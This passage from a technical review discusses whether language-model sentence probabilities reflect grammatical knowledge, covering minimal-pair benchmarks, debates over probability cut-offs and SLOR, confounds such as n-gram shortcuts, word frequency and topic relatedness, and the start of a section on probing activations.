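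$$\log P(s)-\log P(s')\approx-\log\varepsilon-\log A$$

The difference is positive as long as $\varepsilon A$ is below one. The grammatical string should then be more probable than its partner, whether the message is common or bizarre.

The assumption of a constant error rate is only roughly true. Hu and colleagues mention sentences with three nested clauses, which people may be more likely to get wrong. Agreement errors after an attractor are another likely exception. "The key to the cabinets are on the table" is ungrammatical, but Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, note that sentences like it are frequent in ordinary text. A good model of that text should therefore assign them only a slightly lower probability than their grammatical counterparts. In an example from Futrell's (2026) lecture slides, "The keys to the cabinets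 are rusty" is only about 3.25 times as probable as "\*The key to the cabinets are rusty", a difference of less than two bits.

### Why sentences from different pairs don't compare

Suppose that one message has a probability of $10^{-12}$ and another $10^{-16}$, and that an error multiplies the probability by $10^{-3}$. These numbers are invented, as are the sentences:

| Sentence | Probability |
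|---|---|
| The dog was hungry. | $10^{-12}$ |
| \*The dog were hungry. | $10^{-15}$ |
| The yak was bankrupt. | $10^{-16}$ |
| \*The yak were bankrupt. | $10^{-19}$ |

The model passes both pairs by the same margin, but the ungrammatical sentence about the dog is ten times as probable as the grammatical one about the yak. This is because hungry dogs are a much more common topic than bankrupt yaks, not because the model gets the grammar wrong.

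The same arithmetic explains a result that Hu and colleagues report for GPT-2, which assigns a lower probability to "The moons emerge" than to "\*The moon emerge". People usually write about a single moon. The ungrammatical string is one error away from both "The moons emerge" and "The moon emerges", and it gets most of its probability from the second. If the message about one moon has a probability of $10^{-12}$ and the message about several has $10^{-16}$, "\*The moon emerge" has a probability of about $10^{-15}$, which makes it ten times as probable as "The moons emerge".

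"The moons emerge" and "\*The moon emerge" are not a minimal pair under this definition, even though they differ by only one error. The definition also requires the ungrammatical string to be a likely attempt at the same message, and a reader would take "\*The moon emerge" as a slip for "The moon emerges".

In another example of mismatched messages, Hu and colleagues compare "Cordelia went to the store herself" with "\*He went to the store herself". "He" is a far more common subject than "Cordelia", so a model might give the second sentence a higher probability even if it had learned how reflexive pronouns work.

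The message can have a large effect on a string's probability. Futrell reports that GPT-2 gives "\*Snails died the old" a probability of about $2^{-49}$ and "The ancient crustaceans expired" about $2^{-55}$, so the ungrammatical string is about 64 times as probable. GPT-2 gives "Flavorless sour thoughts dream angrily" a probability of $2^{-90}$, compared with $2^{-93}$ for the same words in reverse order. But the grammatical sentence is still about two trillion times less probable than the ungrammatical one about snails.

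### Testing the account

Hu and colleagues derived three predictions and tested them on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. For English they used GPT-2 and a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters, and for Chinese they used a smaller model of each type.

They first predict that the log-probabilities of the two sentences in a pair will rise and fall together across pairs, because both contain the term $\log P(m)$. If probability depended only on grammar, every ungrammatical string would have a probability near zero, whatever it was about. The correlation should also weaken as the messages within the pairs diverge. To estimate how much two messages differed, they turned each sentence into a vector with a model trained to put sentences of similar meaning close together, measured the distance between the vectors, and sorted the pairs into ten equal groups by distance.

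The correlations were strong in both languages and generally fell as the distance grew. But this test is fairly easy to pass because the sentences in a pair share most of their words. Even a model based only on word frequencies would produce correlated scores.

The second prediction is harder to get from word frequencies. Hu and colleagues assume that people rate a sentence by how plausible its message is and by how many errors it contains. Plausibility cancels within a pair, just as the message does, which leaves:

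$$\text{rating}(s)-\text{rating}(s')\approx W\,d\,\log\frac{K}{\varepsilon}$$

Here $d$ is the number of errors, and $W$ is the weight people give to them. The difference in log-probability depends on the same quantity, so pairs that differ greatly in ratings should also differ greatly in probability.

The English test used 1,883 pairs from articles in the journal *Linguistic Inquiry*, and the Chinese test used 213 pairs from a syntax textbook. Native speakers had rated each sentence separately on a seven-point scale. Linguists' examples are often poorly matched. One pair consisted of a sentence about apples that had dropped a short way without much bruising and "\*The submarine emerged an abrupt emergence", so Hu and colleagues kept only the pairs whose wording was reasonably similar.

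Differences in rating correlated with differences in log-probability in both languages. In English, the correlation fell as the meanings diverged, as the account predicts. The Chinese data showed no clear fall. Hu and colleagues suggest that the Chinese pairs varied less in how far apart their meanings were, that the model used to measure meaning was worse, or that Chinese speakers' ratings reflect somewhat different factors. The 213 Chinese pairs were also split into ten groups of at most about 21 each, and a correlation over so few items is unstable. The Chinese result is therefore weak evidence for or against the account.

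### Why no cut-off works

The third prediction, about sentences without partners, grew out of the two studies of GPT-3 mentioned earlier. In 2023 Vittoria Dentella, Fritz Günther and Evelina Leivada asked three OpenAI models whether each of 80 English sentences was grammatically correct. The two GPT-3 models got 59% and 56% right. In *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) wrote a matched partner for each sentence and compared the probabilities instead of asking. The models still had trouble only with nested clauses, and people also did badly on those sentences, getting 47.1% right.

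Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024), in *Reply to Hu et al*, objected that whether a sentence breaks a rule doesn't depend on what it is compared with. If surprisal is informative about grammaticality, they argued, grammatical sentences should fall below some cut-off and ungrammatical ones above it. They found that the best possible cut-off in the same data classified 60% of the sentences correctly for one GPT-3 model and 58% for the other, almost exactly what the models had achieved when asked directly.

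In *Evaluating the Language Abilities of Large Language Models vs. Humans*, Leivada, Dentella and Günther (2024) found that the result held when they repeated the analysis with 13 open models, on both the original sentences and BLiMP. The best cut-off was correct 55% to 61% of the time. They concluded that without a workable cut-off, it isn't clear that probabilities reflect grammatical knowledge at all.

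A model can apply a grammatical rule perfectly even when no probability cut-off separates grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The imaginary model in the dog and yak example never breaks the agreement rule, yet the best cut-off classifies only three of the four sentences correctly. Any cut-off also excludes grammatical sentences that are long enough, because English has infinitely many grammatical sentences and only a finite number can be above the cut-off.

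Hu and colleagues therefore predicted that probability might separate unpaired sentences poorly. To test this, they pooled the sentences from five English data sets and calculated the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one, so 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation. For the dog and yak sentences it is 0.75, because the grammatical sentence scores higher in three of the four possible comparisons.

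How low the AUC falls depends on how much the messages vary. If the log-probabilities of messages follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and every error costs $c$ bits, then for sentences drawn from minimal pairs:

$$\text{AUC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{c}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

$\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If an error lowers a sentence's log probability by 10 bits and the standard deviation is 5 bits, the AUC is 0.92. With a standard deviation of 15 bits, it drops to 0.68. The model passes every minimal pair in both cases. If the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences come from different sources, their messages may differ systematically, and the AUC can fall below 0.5.

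In the test, the AUC never exceeded 0.75, although the models chose correctly in about 80% of the minimal pairs. This result shows only that poor separation and good performance on pairs can occur together, as the account allows. A low AUC isn't evidence that a model knows grammar, since a model with no grammar would also have one. The account also doesn't explain the roughly 20% of pairs the models got wrong. Some of these errors may reflect real gaps in the models' grammar, and others may occur because the messages don't match well enough.

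Hu and colleagues find it counterintuitive that models nearly always write grammatical sentences but use probability so poorly to separate them from ungrammatical ones. Their own account largely explains this. If errors occur at a rate of one in a thousand, at least 999 in every 1,000 sentences sampled from the model will be grammatical. This requires the total probability of all ungrammatical strings to be small, but doesn't require each of them to be less probable than every grammatical string.

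### Correcting for length and word frequency

Raw probability might just be the wrong score. The usual correction is the syntactic log-odds ratio, or SLOR, which Adam Pauls and Dan Klein proposed in 2012:

$$\text{SLOR}(s)=\frac{\log P(s)-\sum_{w\in s}\log p_u(w)}{|s|}$$

Here $p_u(w)$ is how often the word $w$ occurs in text generally, and $|s|$ is the number of words in the sentence. Subtracting the word frequencies keeps a sentence from scoring badly just because it contains a rare word, and dividing by the length keeps it from scoring badly just because it is long.

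Take "I saw a cat" and "I saw a yak", and suppose that their surprisals are 20 and 28 bits. If the surprisals of the separate words, based on their frequencies alone, add up to 36 bits for the first sentence and 44 for the second, then:

$$\text{SLOR(cat)}=\frac{36-20}{4}=4\qquad\text{SLOR(yak)}=\frac{44-28}{4}=4$$

SLOR removes the yak's eight-bit disadvantage. Hu and colleagues show that SLOR equals the average pointwise mutual information between each word and the words before it, which measures how much the context raises a word's probability above its usual level. In both sentences, the context makes each word 16 times as probable on average (a geometric average, because SLOR averages logarithms).

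Dividing by length also removes the problem that only finitely many sentences can lie above a probability cut-off. The average log-probability per word doesn't have to fall as a sentence gets longer, so infinitely many sentences can score above a given value. Lau and colleagues proposed using scores of this kind to predict acceptability. Some of their test sentences had been machine-translated into another language and back, which introduces errors of varying severity. The scores correlated surprisingly well with people's ratings, even though the models were trained without labelled examples.

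Psycholinguists also use SLOR as a control variable in their own experiments. *Graded strength of comparative illusions is explained by Bayesian inference* (2025) includes it so that the effects of word frequency, length and context on people's ratings aren't mistaken for the effect under study.

However, SLOR doesn't correct for the message. "Laptops" is a common word, but it is very unlikely after "a glass of cold", so a sentence about a glass of cold laptops gets a low SLOR despite being grammatical. In the tests by Hu and colleagues, SLOR and the average log-probability per token separated the sentences better than the other scores did, but these were among the scores whose AUC stayed at or below 0.75. (They computed SLOR over tokens, using word-piece frequencies from a large sample of web text, because they had no access to the models' training data.)

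### Odd meanings can cost more than errors

Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence that a drop in probability doesn't identify a grammatical error. In *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, they took 50 ordinary sentences, wrote four variants of each, and measured the surprisal of all of them in eight open models.

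| Condition | Example |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | John was craving a glass of cold water. |
| Less frequent | John was craving a glass of cold beer. |
| Ungrammatical | \*John was craving a glass of water cold. |
| Pragmatically odd | John was craving a glass of cold tears. |
| Semantically odd | John was craving a glass of cold laptops. |

Drinking tears is pragmatically odd but not semantically odd, because tears are drinkable. Leivada and colleagues reasoned that if probability is a proxy for grammaticality, the ungrammatical variants should raise surprisal the most, followed by the semantically odd ones and then the pragmatically odd ones.

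All three raised it far more than the less frequent variants did, by over 7.8 bits in every model, after a statistical adjustment for the frequency and length of the final noun. But the ungrammatical sentences didn't stand out. The table gives the additional surprisal of the odd sentences, in bits, compared with the ungrammatical ones:

| Model | Pragmatically odd | Semantically odd |
|---|---|---|
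| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | +2.25 | +4.75 |
| Gemma-2B | +0.54 | +3.72 |
| Gemma-7B | +0.59 | +3.65 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.94 | +3.78 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | +0.96 | +3.77 |
| Pythia-1B | −0.19 | +3.35 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | +1.27 | +3.82 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.02 | +2.33 |

Semantically odd sentences had significantly higher surprisal than ungrammatical ones in all eight models. For pragmatically odd sentences, the difference was significant only in the DeepSeek model. With 50 items per condition, the lack of a significant difference in the other seven models doesn't show that the two conditions are equal. For Qwen2.5-32B, for instance, the data are compatible with pragmatically odd sentences having anywhere from slightly less surprisal than ungrammatical ones to almost 2.8 bits more.

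Leivada and colleagues compare the problem to judging a dish by people's grimaces. Too much salt makes people grimace, so in an experiment where only the salt varies, grimaces will match the salt perfectly. But a grimace doesn't show that a dish is salty, because too much oregano has the same effect. In their view, minimal-pair benchmarks have the same flaw. They include only grammatical violations, so high surprisal inevitably lines up with ungrammaticality. *Language in vivo vs. in silico* (2025) makes the related argument that a lower probability doesn't mean the model recognises a sentence as incorrect, since people, not the model, treat one as a sign of the other.

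This is a convincing case against using surprisal to detect errors in arbitrary sentences. Treating surprising sentences as ungrammatical would often mean rejecting grammatical ones, especially those with strange meanings.

This argument is much weaker against minimal pairs. If someone reliably grimaces at the saltier of two otherwise identical dishes, they can taste salt, even if they also grimace at oregano. The experimenter knows that salt is the cause because nothing else differs. Similarly, the design of the sentences in a minimal-pair test connects the probability difference to grammar, so grammatical errors don't need to produce a unique pattern in the probabilities.

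The account of messages and errors also gives no reason to expect such a pattern. "Water cold" and "cold water" convey the same message, so the difference in their probabilities shows how much the error lowers probability. "Cold laptops" conveys a different and much less probable message, and nothing limits how much that can lower the probability of the string. Hu and colleagues say that an improbable message can lower it more than a grammatical error does. Leivada and colleagues regard this as a retreat from earlier claims. They have a point, because the 2024 letter concluded from the minimal pairs that the models had "strong and human-like grammatical generalization capabilities", which is a much stronger claim than that errors lower probability.

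The two sentences in a minimal pair may differ in more than grammaticality. "Water cold" is ungrammatical in this sentence, but it is also a rare sequence of words. Leivada and colleagues argue that the models may assign low probability to patterns that were absent from their training data, without having learned the rule. Comparing probabilities within a pair can't rule this out unless the researcher chooses test items that also control for how familiar the word sequences are.

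Leivada and colleagues measured the log-probabilities of sentences, which come from the models' output. They didn't examine any activations, although they call their measurements a direct investigation of the models' "internal states". Their results therefore leave open whether the models internally distinguish ungrammatical sentences from odd ones. They recommend probing and analyzing representations as further methods.

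They also tested only one kind of error, an adjective placed after its noun. They acknowledge that models trained on several languages may assign this order lower surprisal because it is normal in Spanish and other Romance languages. Even in English an adjective can follow its noun if more words come after it, as in "water cold enough to hurt your teeth", so the sentence about John isn't clearly wrong until the full stop. A different error might have raised surprisal more, so the ranking of the conditions probably shouldn't be generalised. The overlap between the conditions is a safer finding, because the tests of unpaired sentences found substantial overlap across many more constructions.

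### Comparing models with people

The dispute is also about what counts as a fair comparison with human speakers. Leivada, Dentella and Günther accuse their opponents of double standards because people judged single sentences against a fixed criterion, while the models only had to favour one sentence over another. Speakers can tell that a sentence is wrong without comparing it to a matched one. If a model needs that comparison, they argue, it already differs from a person.

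Hu and colleagues reply that a test has to suit what it tests. Language models learn to predict text, so asking one whether a sentence is grammatical adds demands unrelated to its knowledge of grammar. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, call overlooking such demands "auxiliary oversight". They also warn against dismissing a model's way of doing something merely because people do it differently.

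Leivada and colleagues argue that this reply only makes the double standard explicit. People judge sentences very easily, they say, so the task itself can't be unreasonably demanding, and a model that struggles with it isn't behaving like a person. They also point out that nobody can read sentence probabilities from a human brain, so the 2024 letter had to compare the models' probabilities with people's yes-or-no judgements. The correlations were strong, at −0.74 and −0.67 for the two GPT-3 models. The negative sign means that the less surprising a sentence was relative to its partner, the more people accepted it. Leivada and colleagues think the correlations could arise simply because sentences that people find well formed are more common in the training data.

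Even the direct questions gave disputed results. Hu, Mahowald and colleagues asked the models again in the exact wording the human participants had seen, with "C" for correct and "N" for not correct. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 did better than people when graded by the original answer key. Leivada, Günther and Dentella objected to how Hu, Mahowald and colleagues had scored some replies. For example, one model had answered "I will be meeting with John and Karen C", which counted as a correct "C".

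Some answers in the key were also questionable. The key listed "Gary still perhaps drives to work" as ungrammatical, but 43% of participants accepted it. It also marked "themselves" as an error when it referred to one person, although that usage is normal for some speakers. Participants fell into two groups on those sentences, so some of the apparent human errors were probably differences between varieties of English.

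A simple way to give people and models the same task is to show people the minimal pairs, as BLiMP did. Whether models can judge single sentences as people do is a separate question. Raw probability is no use for answering it, because it wouldn't separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones even in a model with perfect grammar.

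## Correct choices made for the wrong reasons

A grammatical error lowers a sentence's probability, but every other difference between the two sentences in a pair can also affect which one is more probable. If another difference favours the grammatical sentence, a model can choose it without having learned the rule that the researcher meant to test. A model that has learned the rule can also fail because another difference favours the ungrammatical sentence. Some of these effects change accuracy by about one percentage point, others by more than seventy.

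### Short word sequences

In "These casseroles disgust Kayla", the subject comes right before the verb. A model could prefer this sentence to "\*These casseroles disgusts Kayla" without having learned what a subject is, just because words like "casseroles" seldom come directly before words like "disgusts".

Researchers use n-gram models to find out how many minimal pairs a model can get right from short word sequences alone. A 5-gram model estimates each word's probability from the four words before it, using counts of short sequences in its training text. It has no representation of subjects or clauses, so if it gets a pair right, another model could also do so without one.

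In 2023, Vázquez Martínez and colleagues showed in *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* how much of BLiMP can be solved with this shortcut. Four of its six sets on subject-verb agreement put the subject next to the verb. The other two put another noun between them, but the subject is always the first noun, so a rule that matches the verb to the first noun passes all six. A 5-gram model scored only slightly below the neural models on the four adjacent sets, but far below chance on the other two. The neural models also did worse on those two, by up to 20.5 percentage points.

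Vázquez Martínez and colleagues wrote a simple rule for each of BLiMP's 67 sets, such as choosing the sentence that contains a certain word. These rules averaged 84.35%, compared with 81.5% for GPT-2 and 79.6% for Llama-3. The comparison wasn't fair, because the people who wrote the rules already knew the answers. But the result means that a high BLiMP average isn't enough by itself to establish that a model knows anything about sentence structure.

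They also compared BabyBERTa, a small neural model trained on speech to children, with two 5-gram models trained on the same text, one on its words and the other on its parts of speech. On about a third of the BLiMP sets, at least one of the 5-gram models beat BabyBERTa.

That comparison is now mainly of historical interest, since BabyBERTa is tiny by current standards. Güven, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *BLiMPPI*, used n-gram models to analyse much larger ones. Their benchmark has 12,866 pairs in 33 languages and tests negative polarity items such as "ever" and "anymore". Most of the sentences come from collections of parsed text. A program finds a sentence with such an item and usually removes or replaces the licenser, the word that makes the item acceptable:

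- It suddenly did not seem to matter anymore.
- \*It suddenly did seem to matter anymore.

Güven and colleagues trained a 5-gram model for each language and call a pair n-gram solvable if that model gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. In the pair above, "not" comes four words before "anymore", close enough for the 5-gram model to use it. In "No woman who struggles with the condition of lactose intolerance ever drinks milk", "No" comes ten words before "ever", which is too far. The 5-gram models averaged 63.2% over the 33 languages, where guessing would give 50%.

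They then tested 14 neural models. Twelve are multilingual, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and come from the Llama, Aya, Gemma, Qwen and Apertus families. The other two are versions of Goldfish, a series of small models that each learn a single language, from either 100 megabytes or one gigabyte of text. Here is the accuracy of some of them on the two kinds of pair:

| Model | Solvable | Unsolvable | Gap in points |
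|---|---|---|---|
| Goldfish, 100 MB | 93.5% | 73.6% | 19.9 |
| Goldfish, 1 GB | 98.5% | 87.8% | 10.7 |
| Gemma 3, 1B | 92.5% | 79.4% | 13.1 |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 96.1% | 86.6% | 9.5 |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 97.9% | 94.2% | 3.7 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 98.9% | 96.1% | 2.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 96.9% | 90.0% | 6.9 |
| Average of the 12 multilingual models | 94.5% | 87.7% | 6.8 |

N-gram solvability predicted the models' success better than any other factor Güven and colleagues checked. Accuracy also fell in every model as the distance between the item and its licenser grew, though less in the larger ones. The variety of contexts in which an item can occur made a significant difference to only a few models. The amount of web text in the language mattered for Llama, Aya and Qwen, but not for Gemma and Apertus, whose developers prioritized training on many languages.

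The gap doesn't prove that the models rely on short sequences, because solvable pairs also tend to have the licenser closer to the item, which may be what makes them easier. The 5-gram models also get some pairs right by luck. In Turkish, where negation is a suffix on the verb, a 5-gram model treats "yapmadı" ("didn't do") and "yaptı" ("did") as unrelated words, so it can fail a pair even when the item and the verb are next to each other. An unsolvable pair therefore doesn't always require knowledge of sentence structure.

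The scores on unsolvable pairs are more informative. A model that had learned only what the 5-gram model had learned would get all of these pairs wrong, and one that guessed would get half right. Gemma 3 27B got 96.1% right. The larger Goldfish models got 87.8% right, although their training text was about the same size as the 5-gram models' and came from the same collection. Short sequences probably account for some of the models' successes, but they can't account for most.

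### Word frequency and sentence length

Rare words should make little difference to which sentence a model prefers if both sentences in the pair contain them. White and Arase (2026) tested this in *FreqBLiMP* by regenerating all 67 BLiMP sets three times, once each with common, rare and very rare words. A typical word in the very rare version is over 150 times rarer than one in the common version. One of the pairs with rare words is "This taxonomy alters these dealerships" and "\*This taxonomy alters this dealerships".

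In every model, the average log-probability per word fell steadily as the words became rarer, but accuracy hardly changed. From the common to the very rare versions, the accuracy of seven models without chat training fell by between 0.6 points (Qwen2.5-7B) and 2.6 points (Gemma 4 31B).

The losses were mostly in sets that depend on the properties of particular words. Consider this pair:

- All fitters are lauded by most laymen.
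- \*All fitters are toiled by most laymen.

To choose correctly, a model must have learned that "laud" takes an object and "toil" doesn't. A model that has learned that only verbs with objects can form a passive might still fail the pair if its training data contained "toil" too rarely to show whether it takes an object. Agreement doesn't require such facts about individual words, because a noun's ending usually shows whether it is plural, and accuracy in the sets on word forms held steady or rose slightly.

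In *Does Episodic Memory Help Close the Lexical Frequency Gap*, Liu and Kim (2026) report much larger effects for GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Its accuracy fell from 96% with frequent words to 71% with rare ones on subject-verb agreement, and from 89% to 41% on relative clauses. But they sorted existing pairs by word frequency instead of writing new versions of the same pairs, so the pairs with rare words may also differ in other ways. The 41% score suggests that they do, since a model that lacked the rule should score about 50%. White and Arase control for this better and tested newer and larger models, so their small effect is probably the better guide to current models.

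Frequency and length matter more when the two sentences don't match. Tjuatja, Neubig and colleagues (2024), in *What Goes Into a LM Acceptability Judgment?*, asked whether SLOR, the usual correction for both, adjusts scores by the right amount. They added two adjustable numbers to its formula, $\beta$ and $\gamma$:

$$\text{score}(s)=\frac{\log P(s)-\beta\sum_{w\in s}\log p_u(w)+\gamma}{|s|}$$

This is SLOR when $\beta=1$ and $\gamma=0$. They fitted both numbers separately for each Pythia and OPT model, using people's ratings of 1,450 sentences from *Linguistic Inquiry*. The fitted $\beta$ was always below 1, so SLOR corrects too much for word frequency. In the Pythia models, whose results they describe in most detail, $\gamma$ was always positive, so dividing by length corrects too much for length.

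Suppose that "I saw a cat" has 20 bits of surprisal and "I saw a yak" has 25, and that their word frequencies alone would give 36 and 44 bits. Replacing "cat" with "yak" then adds eight bits to the frequency-based surprisal but only five to the model's. SLOR subtracts the full eight bits, so it gives the yak sentence 4.75 and the cat sentence 4, as though the yak sentence were more acceptable. With $\beta=0.625$ and $\gamma=0$, both sentences score 0.625.

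Larger models need less correction for frequency because they predict rare words better from context, so no single correction suits all models. Tjuatja and colleagues found that the fitted score's correlation with people's ratings was up to 0.17 higher than SLOR's and up to 0.33 higher than raw log-probability's. A pair of sentences with equal length and equally frequent words needs no correction, because $\beta$ and $\gamma$ change both scores by the same amount.

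A small difference in length may not matter much. In Güven and colleagues' pairs for seven languages, the program made some ungrammatical sentences by deleting the licenser, which left them one word shorter, and others by replacing it with another word. The multilingual models averaged 90.8% on the pairs with a deletion and 93.1% on those with a replacement.

### Topic and plausibility

Language models tend to give high probabilities to words that fit the topic. In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) tested whether this tendency can outweigh a model's sensitivity to what is possible. They used sets of sentences from a psycholinguistic experiment, where the sentences within each set differ only in the last word. In one set, the sentences begin "The cure for the disease was discovered by the" and end with "doctor", "guest", "medication" or "stamp".

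All four sentences are grammatical, but only people can discover cures, so the last two are impossible if taken literally. "Doctor" and "medication" are related to the topic, while "guest" and "stamp" are not. A model passes a pair if it gives the possible sentence a higher probability than the impossible one. The English test had 154 pairs of each type. The models included versions of Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Mistral, all without chat training.

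| Possible word | Impossible word | Lowest to highest accuracy among the models |
|---|---|---|
| doctor (typical, related) | stamp (unrelated) | 95.5% to 100% |
| doctor (typical, related) | medication (related) | 85.8% to 98.1% |
| guest (unusual, unrelated) | stamp (unrelated) | 68.4% to 84.5% |
| guest (unusual, unrelated) | medication (related) | 16.8% to 42.6% |

When relatedness favoured the impossible sentence, every model scored below 50%. The best scores in the last row are close to what a model could get by guessing on 154 pairs, but most are clearly worse. Scores on a similar test in Mandarin ranged from 22.4% to 50.0%.

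Michaelov and colleagues also tested ten sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, at 20 points during training. Accuracy improved on the other comparisons, but even the largest models stayed at or below chance on pairs like "guest" and "medication". The frequency of the final words also affected the results, but relatedness had a clear effect in an analysis that controlled for frequency and for how plausible people found the sentences.

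The models are sensitive to whether a word names a person or an object. When neither word was related to the topic, they preferred "guest" to "stamp" well above chance. But relatedness to the topic has a stronger effect here.

The same can happen in a test of grammar. Some contrasts in BLiMP depend on whether a noun is animate, and whenever the two sentences in a pair use different nouns or verbs, those words may fit the rest of the sentence better in one than in the other. If the word in the grammatical sentence fits better, the model can choose that sentence without having learned the rule, and if it fits worse, the model can choose the wrong sentence despite having learned it.

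### Preceding sentences

Benchmarks usually present each sentence on its own, but models train on long stretches of text. Sinha, Gauthier and colleagues therefore put the same text before both sentences of a pair and measured how accuracy changed (*Language model acceptability judgements are not always robust to context*, 2022). They tested GPT-2 and five models from Meta's OPT family on inputs of up to 1,000 tokens.

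Unrelated text from Wikipedia made almost no difference to accuracy. Acceptable sentences from the same test set raised it by up to 20 points, while unacceptable ones lowered it sharply, and the effect grew with the length of the text. With more than 700 tokens of unacceptable sentences, the accuracy of OPT 6.7B, the largest of the six models, fell by more than 70 points. It fell by no more than 20 points when the unacceptable sentences broke rules other than the one being tested.

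Suppose a model reads "\*The boys sings. \*The teachers smiles. \*The doctors waits." and many similar sentences, and then prefers "\*The dogs barks" to "The dogs bark". It fails the pair, but it must have picked up what the earlier sentences had in common, because a model that couldn't tell the two verb forms apart would stay near 50% accuracy. Sinha and colleagues found that shared words and similar grammatical relations didn't explain the effect. They attribute it to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from its input without any change to its parameters.

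GPT-2 and OPT are old models, so the sizes of these effects may not hold for current ones. But context still matters in newer models. In 2024 experiments by Ide and colleagues, one introductory sentence about grammatical acceptability raised the accuracy of every model. A low score after a long prompt full of errors is weak evidence that a model lacks the rule, because the prompt may have caused the failures. Accuracy without the prompt, or after unrelated text, is a better measure of what the model learned in training.

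### Loosely matched pairs can hide knowledge

Vázquez Martínez and colleagues argue that a model's success proves little if it could have succeeded without human-like knowledge of grammar. Failures are ambiguous too. Hu and colleagues, replying to critics of the models, point out that a model can prefer the ungrammatical sentence in a loosely matched pair just because that sentence's message is more probable.

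This is a problem for LI-Adger, the collection that Vázquez Martínez and colleagues recommend instead of templates. It covers 519 types of sentence from *Linguistic Inquiry* and a syntax textbook, with eight hand-written versions of each. The sentences are more varied and more plausible than BLiMP's, but some pairs are harder to match. One pair is "John tried to win" and "\*John tried himself to win". The extra word lowers the probability of the second sentence whether or not it is grammatical, so a model can pass this pair too easily. When the grammatical sentence is the longer one, the same effect makes the pair harder to pass.

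Using natural sentences doesn't remove the shortcuts either. On this collection, a model based on three-word sequences and scored with SLOR did about as well as the BabyBERTa models. The collection is more useful for measuring how much a model's scores depend on vocabulary, because the eight versions of a sentence type have the same structure. After standardising all the scores, Vázquez Martínez and colleagues found that people's ratings varied across the eight versions by 0.288 standard deviations on average, and the neural models' scores by 0.451 to 0.554. A model whose scores vary that much will probably fail some pairs because of their vocabulary.

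### Checks on a pair-based score

An acceptability score is much better evidence of grammatical knowledge if the two sentences have the same number of tokens under the model's own tokeniser and share every word except those that carry the contrast. Any words that differ should be about equally frequent and fit the topic equally well. Frequency depends on the training text, so a test can be fair to one model and unfair to another. *Is Child-Directed Language Optimized for Word Learning?* (2026) describes a way to compare models trained on different corpora more fairly, by generating a separate test set for each corpus with words from comparable frequency ranges.

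The researcher should also run an n-gram model, which takes little compute, and report the neural model's accuracy on the pairs that the n-gram model gets wrong. Güven and colleagues argue that such baselines should be standard in this kind of work. An overall score of 90% is more impressive if the model does almost as well on those pairs.

The test should include distractors in different positions. If a researcher pairs "The author near the senators is good" with its "are" version, a model that matches the verb to the nearest noun will choose the wrong one, but a model that matches it to the first noun will choose the right one. "According to the senators, the author is good" gives the opposite results, so a test with both sentences detects either shortcut.

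A thousand pairs from a single template are close to one test repeated with different words. In an island test from Zorro, a simpler benchmark modelled on BLiMP, a model can get every pair right by choosing the sentence whose third-last word is "the". Using several templates for the same rule makes such coincidences less likely to decide the result. Several models also match or outperform people on BLiMP's ellipsis tests, but Graichen and colleagues warn that these tests cover only certain omissions within noun phrases, where errors may simply be easy to detect.

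Finally, people should check the sentences. Güven and colleagues asked speakers of 17 languages to review samples of their pairs, and in 9.6% of the judgements the speakers said the intended contrast was missing. The rate for English was 30%, based on one person's review of 30 pairs. Two thirds of each sample were pairs on which the models had especially strong preferences, so these rates don't apply to the whole benchmark. One problem was that "anyone" can be acceptable without a negation, as in "She talks to anyone". Another was that replacing "without" by "with" produced strings like "\*They sat there for a short time with saying anything", which are ungrammatical because of the preposition, not because of "anything". Güven and colleagues removed "anyone" from the English test and swapped the prepositions only before noun phrases.

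Judgements copied from published linguistics also need this check. LI-Adger marks "Sarah accurately counted the change" as unacceptable and "Sarah counted the change accurately" as acceptable. On a standardised scale, people gave them average ratings of 1.21 and 1.23, so a model's choice between them is no evidence about its grammar.

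## Reading grammatical information from a model's internal states

A model that prefers "The author near the senators is good" to the version with "are" may have computed that the subject is singular, or it may rely on another cue that the test didn't rule out. Researchers can't tell which from the probabilities, so they also examine the model's activations.

### Preferred, readable, used

It helps to separate three claims about the senators example, because each needs its own evidence.

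| Claim | What it means here | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred | The model gives "is" a higher probability than "are". | Probabilities on well-matched minimal pairs |
| Readable | The activations before the verb reveal that the subject is singular. | A classifier that predicts the subject's number in new sentences, with controls for what the classifier itself has learned |
| Used | The model chooses "is" because of that information. | A change to the information, followed by a change in the predicted verb |

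A model could prefer "is", and a classifier could detect from its activations that the subject is singular, even if the model chooses verbs by matching them to the first noun. A model can also use information that a particular classifier can't detect, if the activations encode it in a form too complex for that classifier.

Amini, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) also point out, in *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax*, that a classifier can show that a model's activations contain information about grammatical gender, but not whether the model uses it in its predictions. Millière describes an experiment in which Yanai Elazar and colleagues removed information such as part of speech from a model's activations and measured how much worse its predictions became. Removing information that was easy to read from the activations didn't always have much effect.

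### How a probe works

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read a property from a model's activations. To read the subject's number, the researcher would:

1. Collect sentence openings like "The author near the senators" and label each one singular or plural, according to its subject.
2. Run the language model on each opening and record the activation at one layer and one token. Here the natural choice is "senators", the last token before the verb.
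3. Train the probe to predict the labels from most of these activations, without changing the language model.
4. Test the probe on the remaining openings.

The most common design is a linear probe, which multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds up the results:

$$P(\text{singular}\mid h)=\sigma(w\cdot h+b),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

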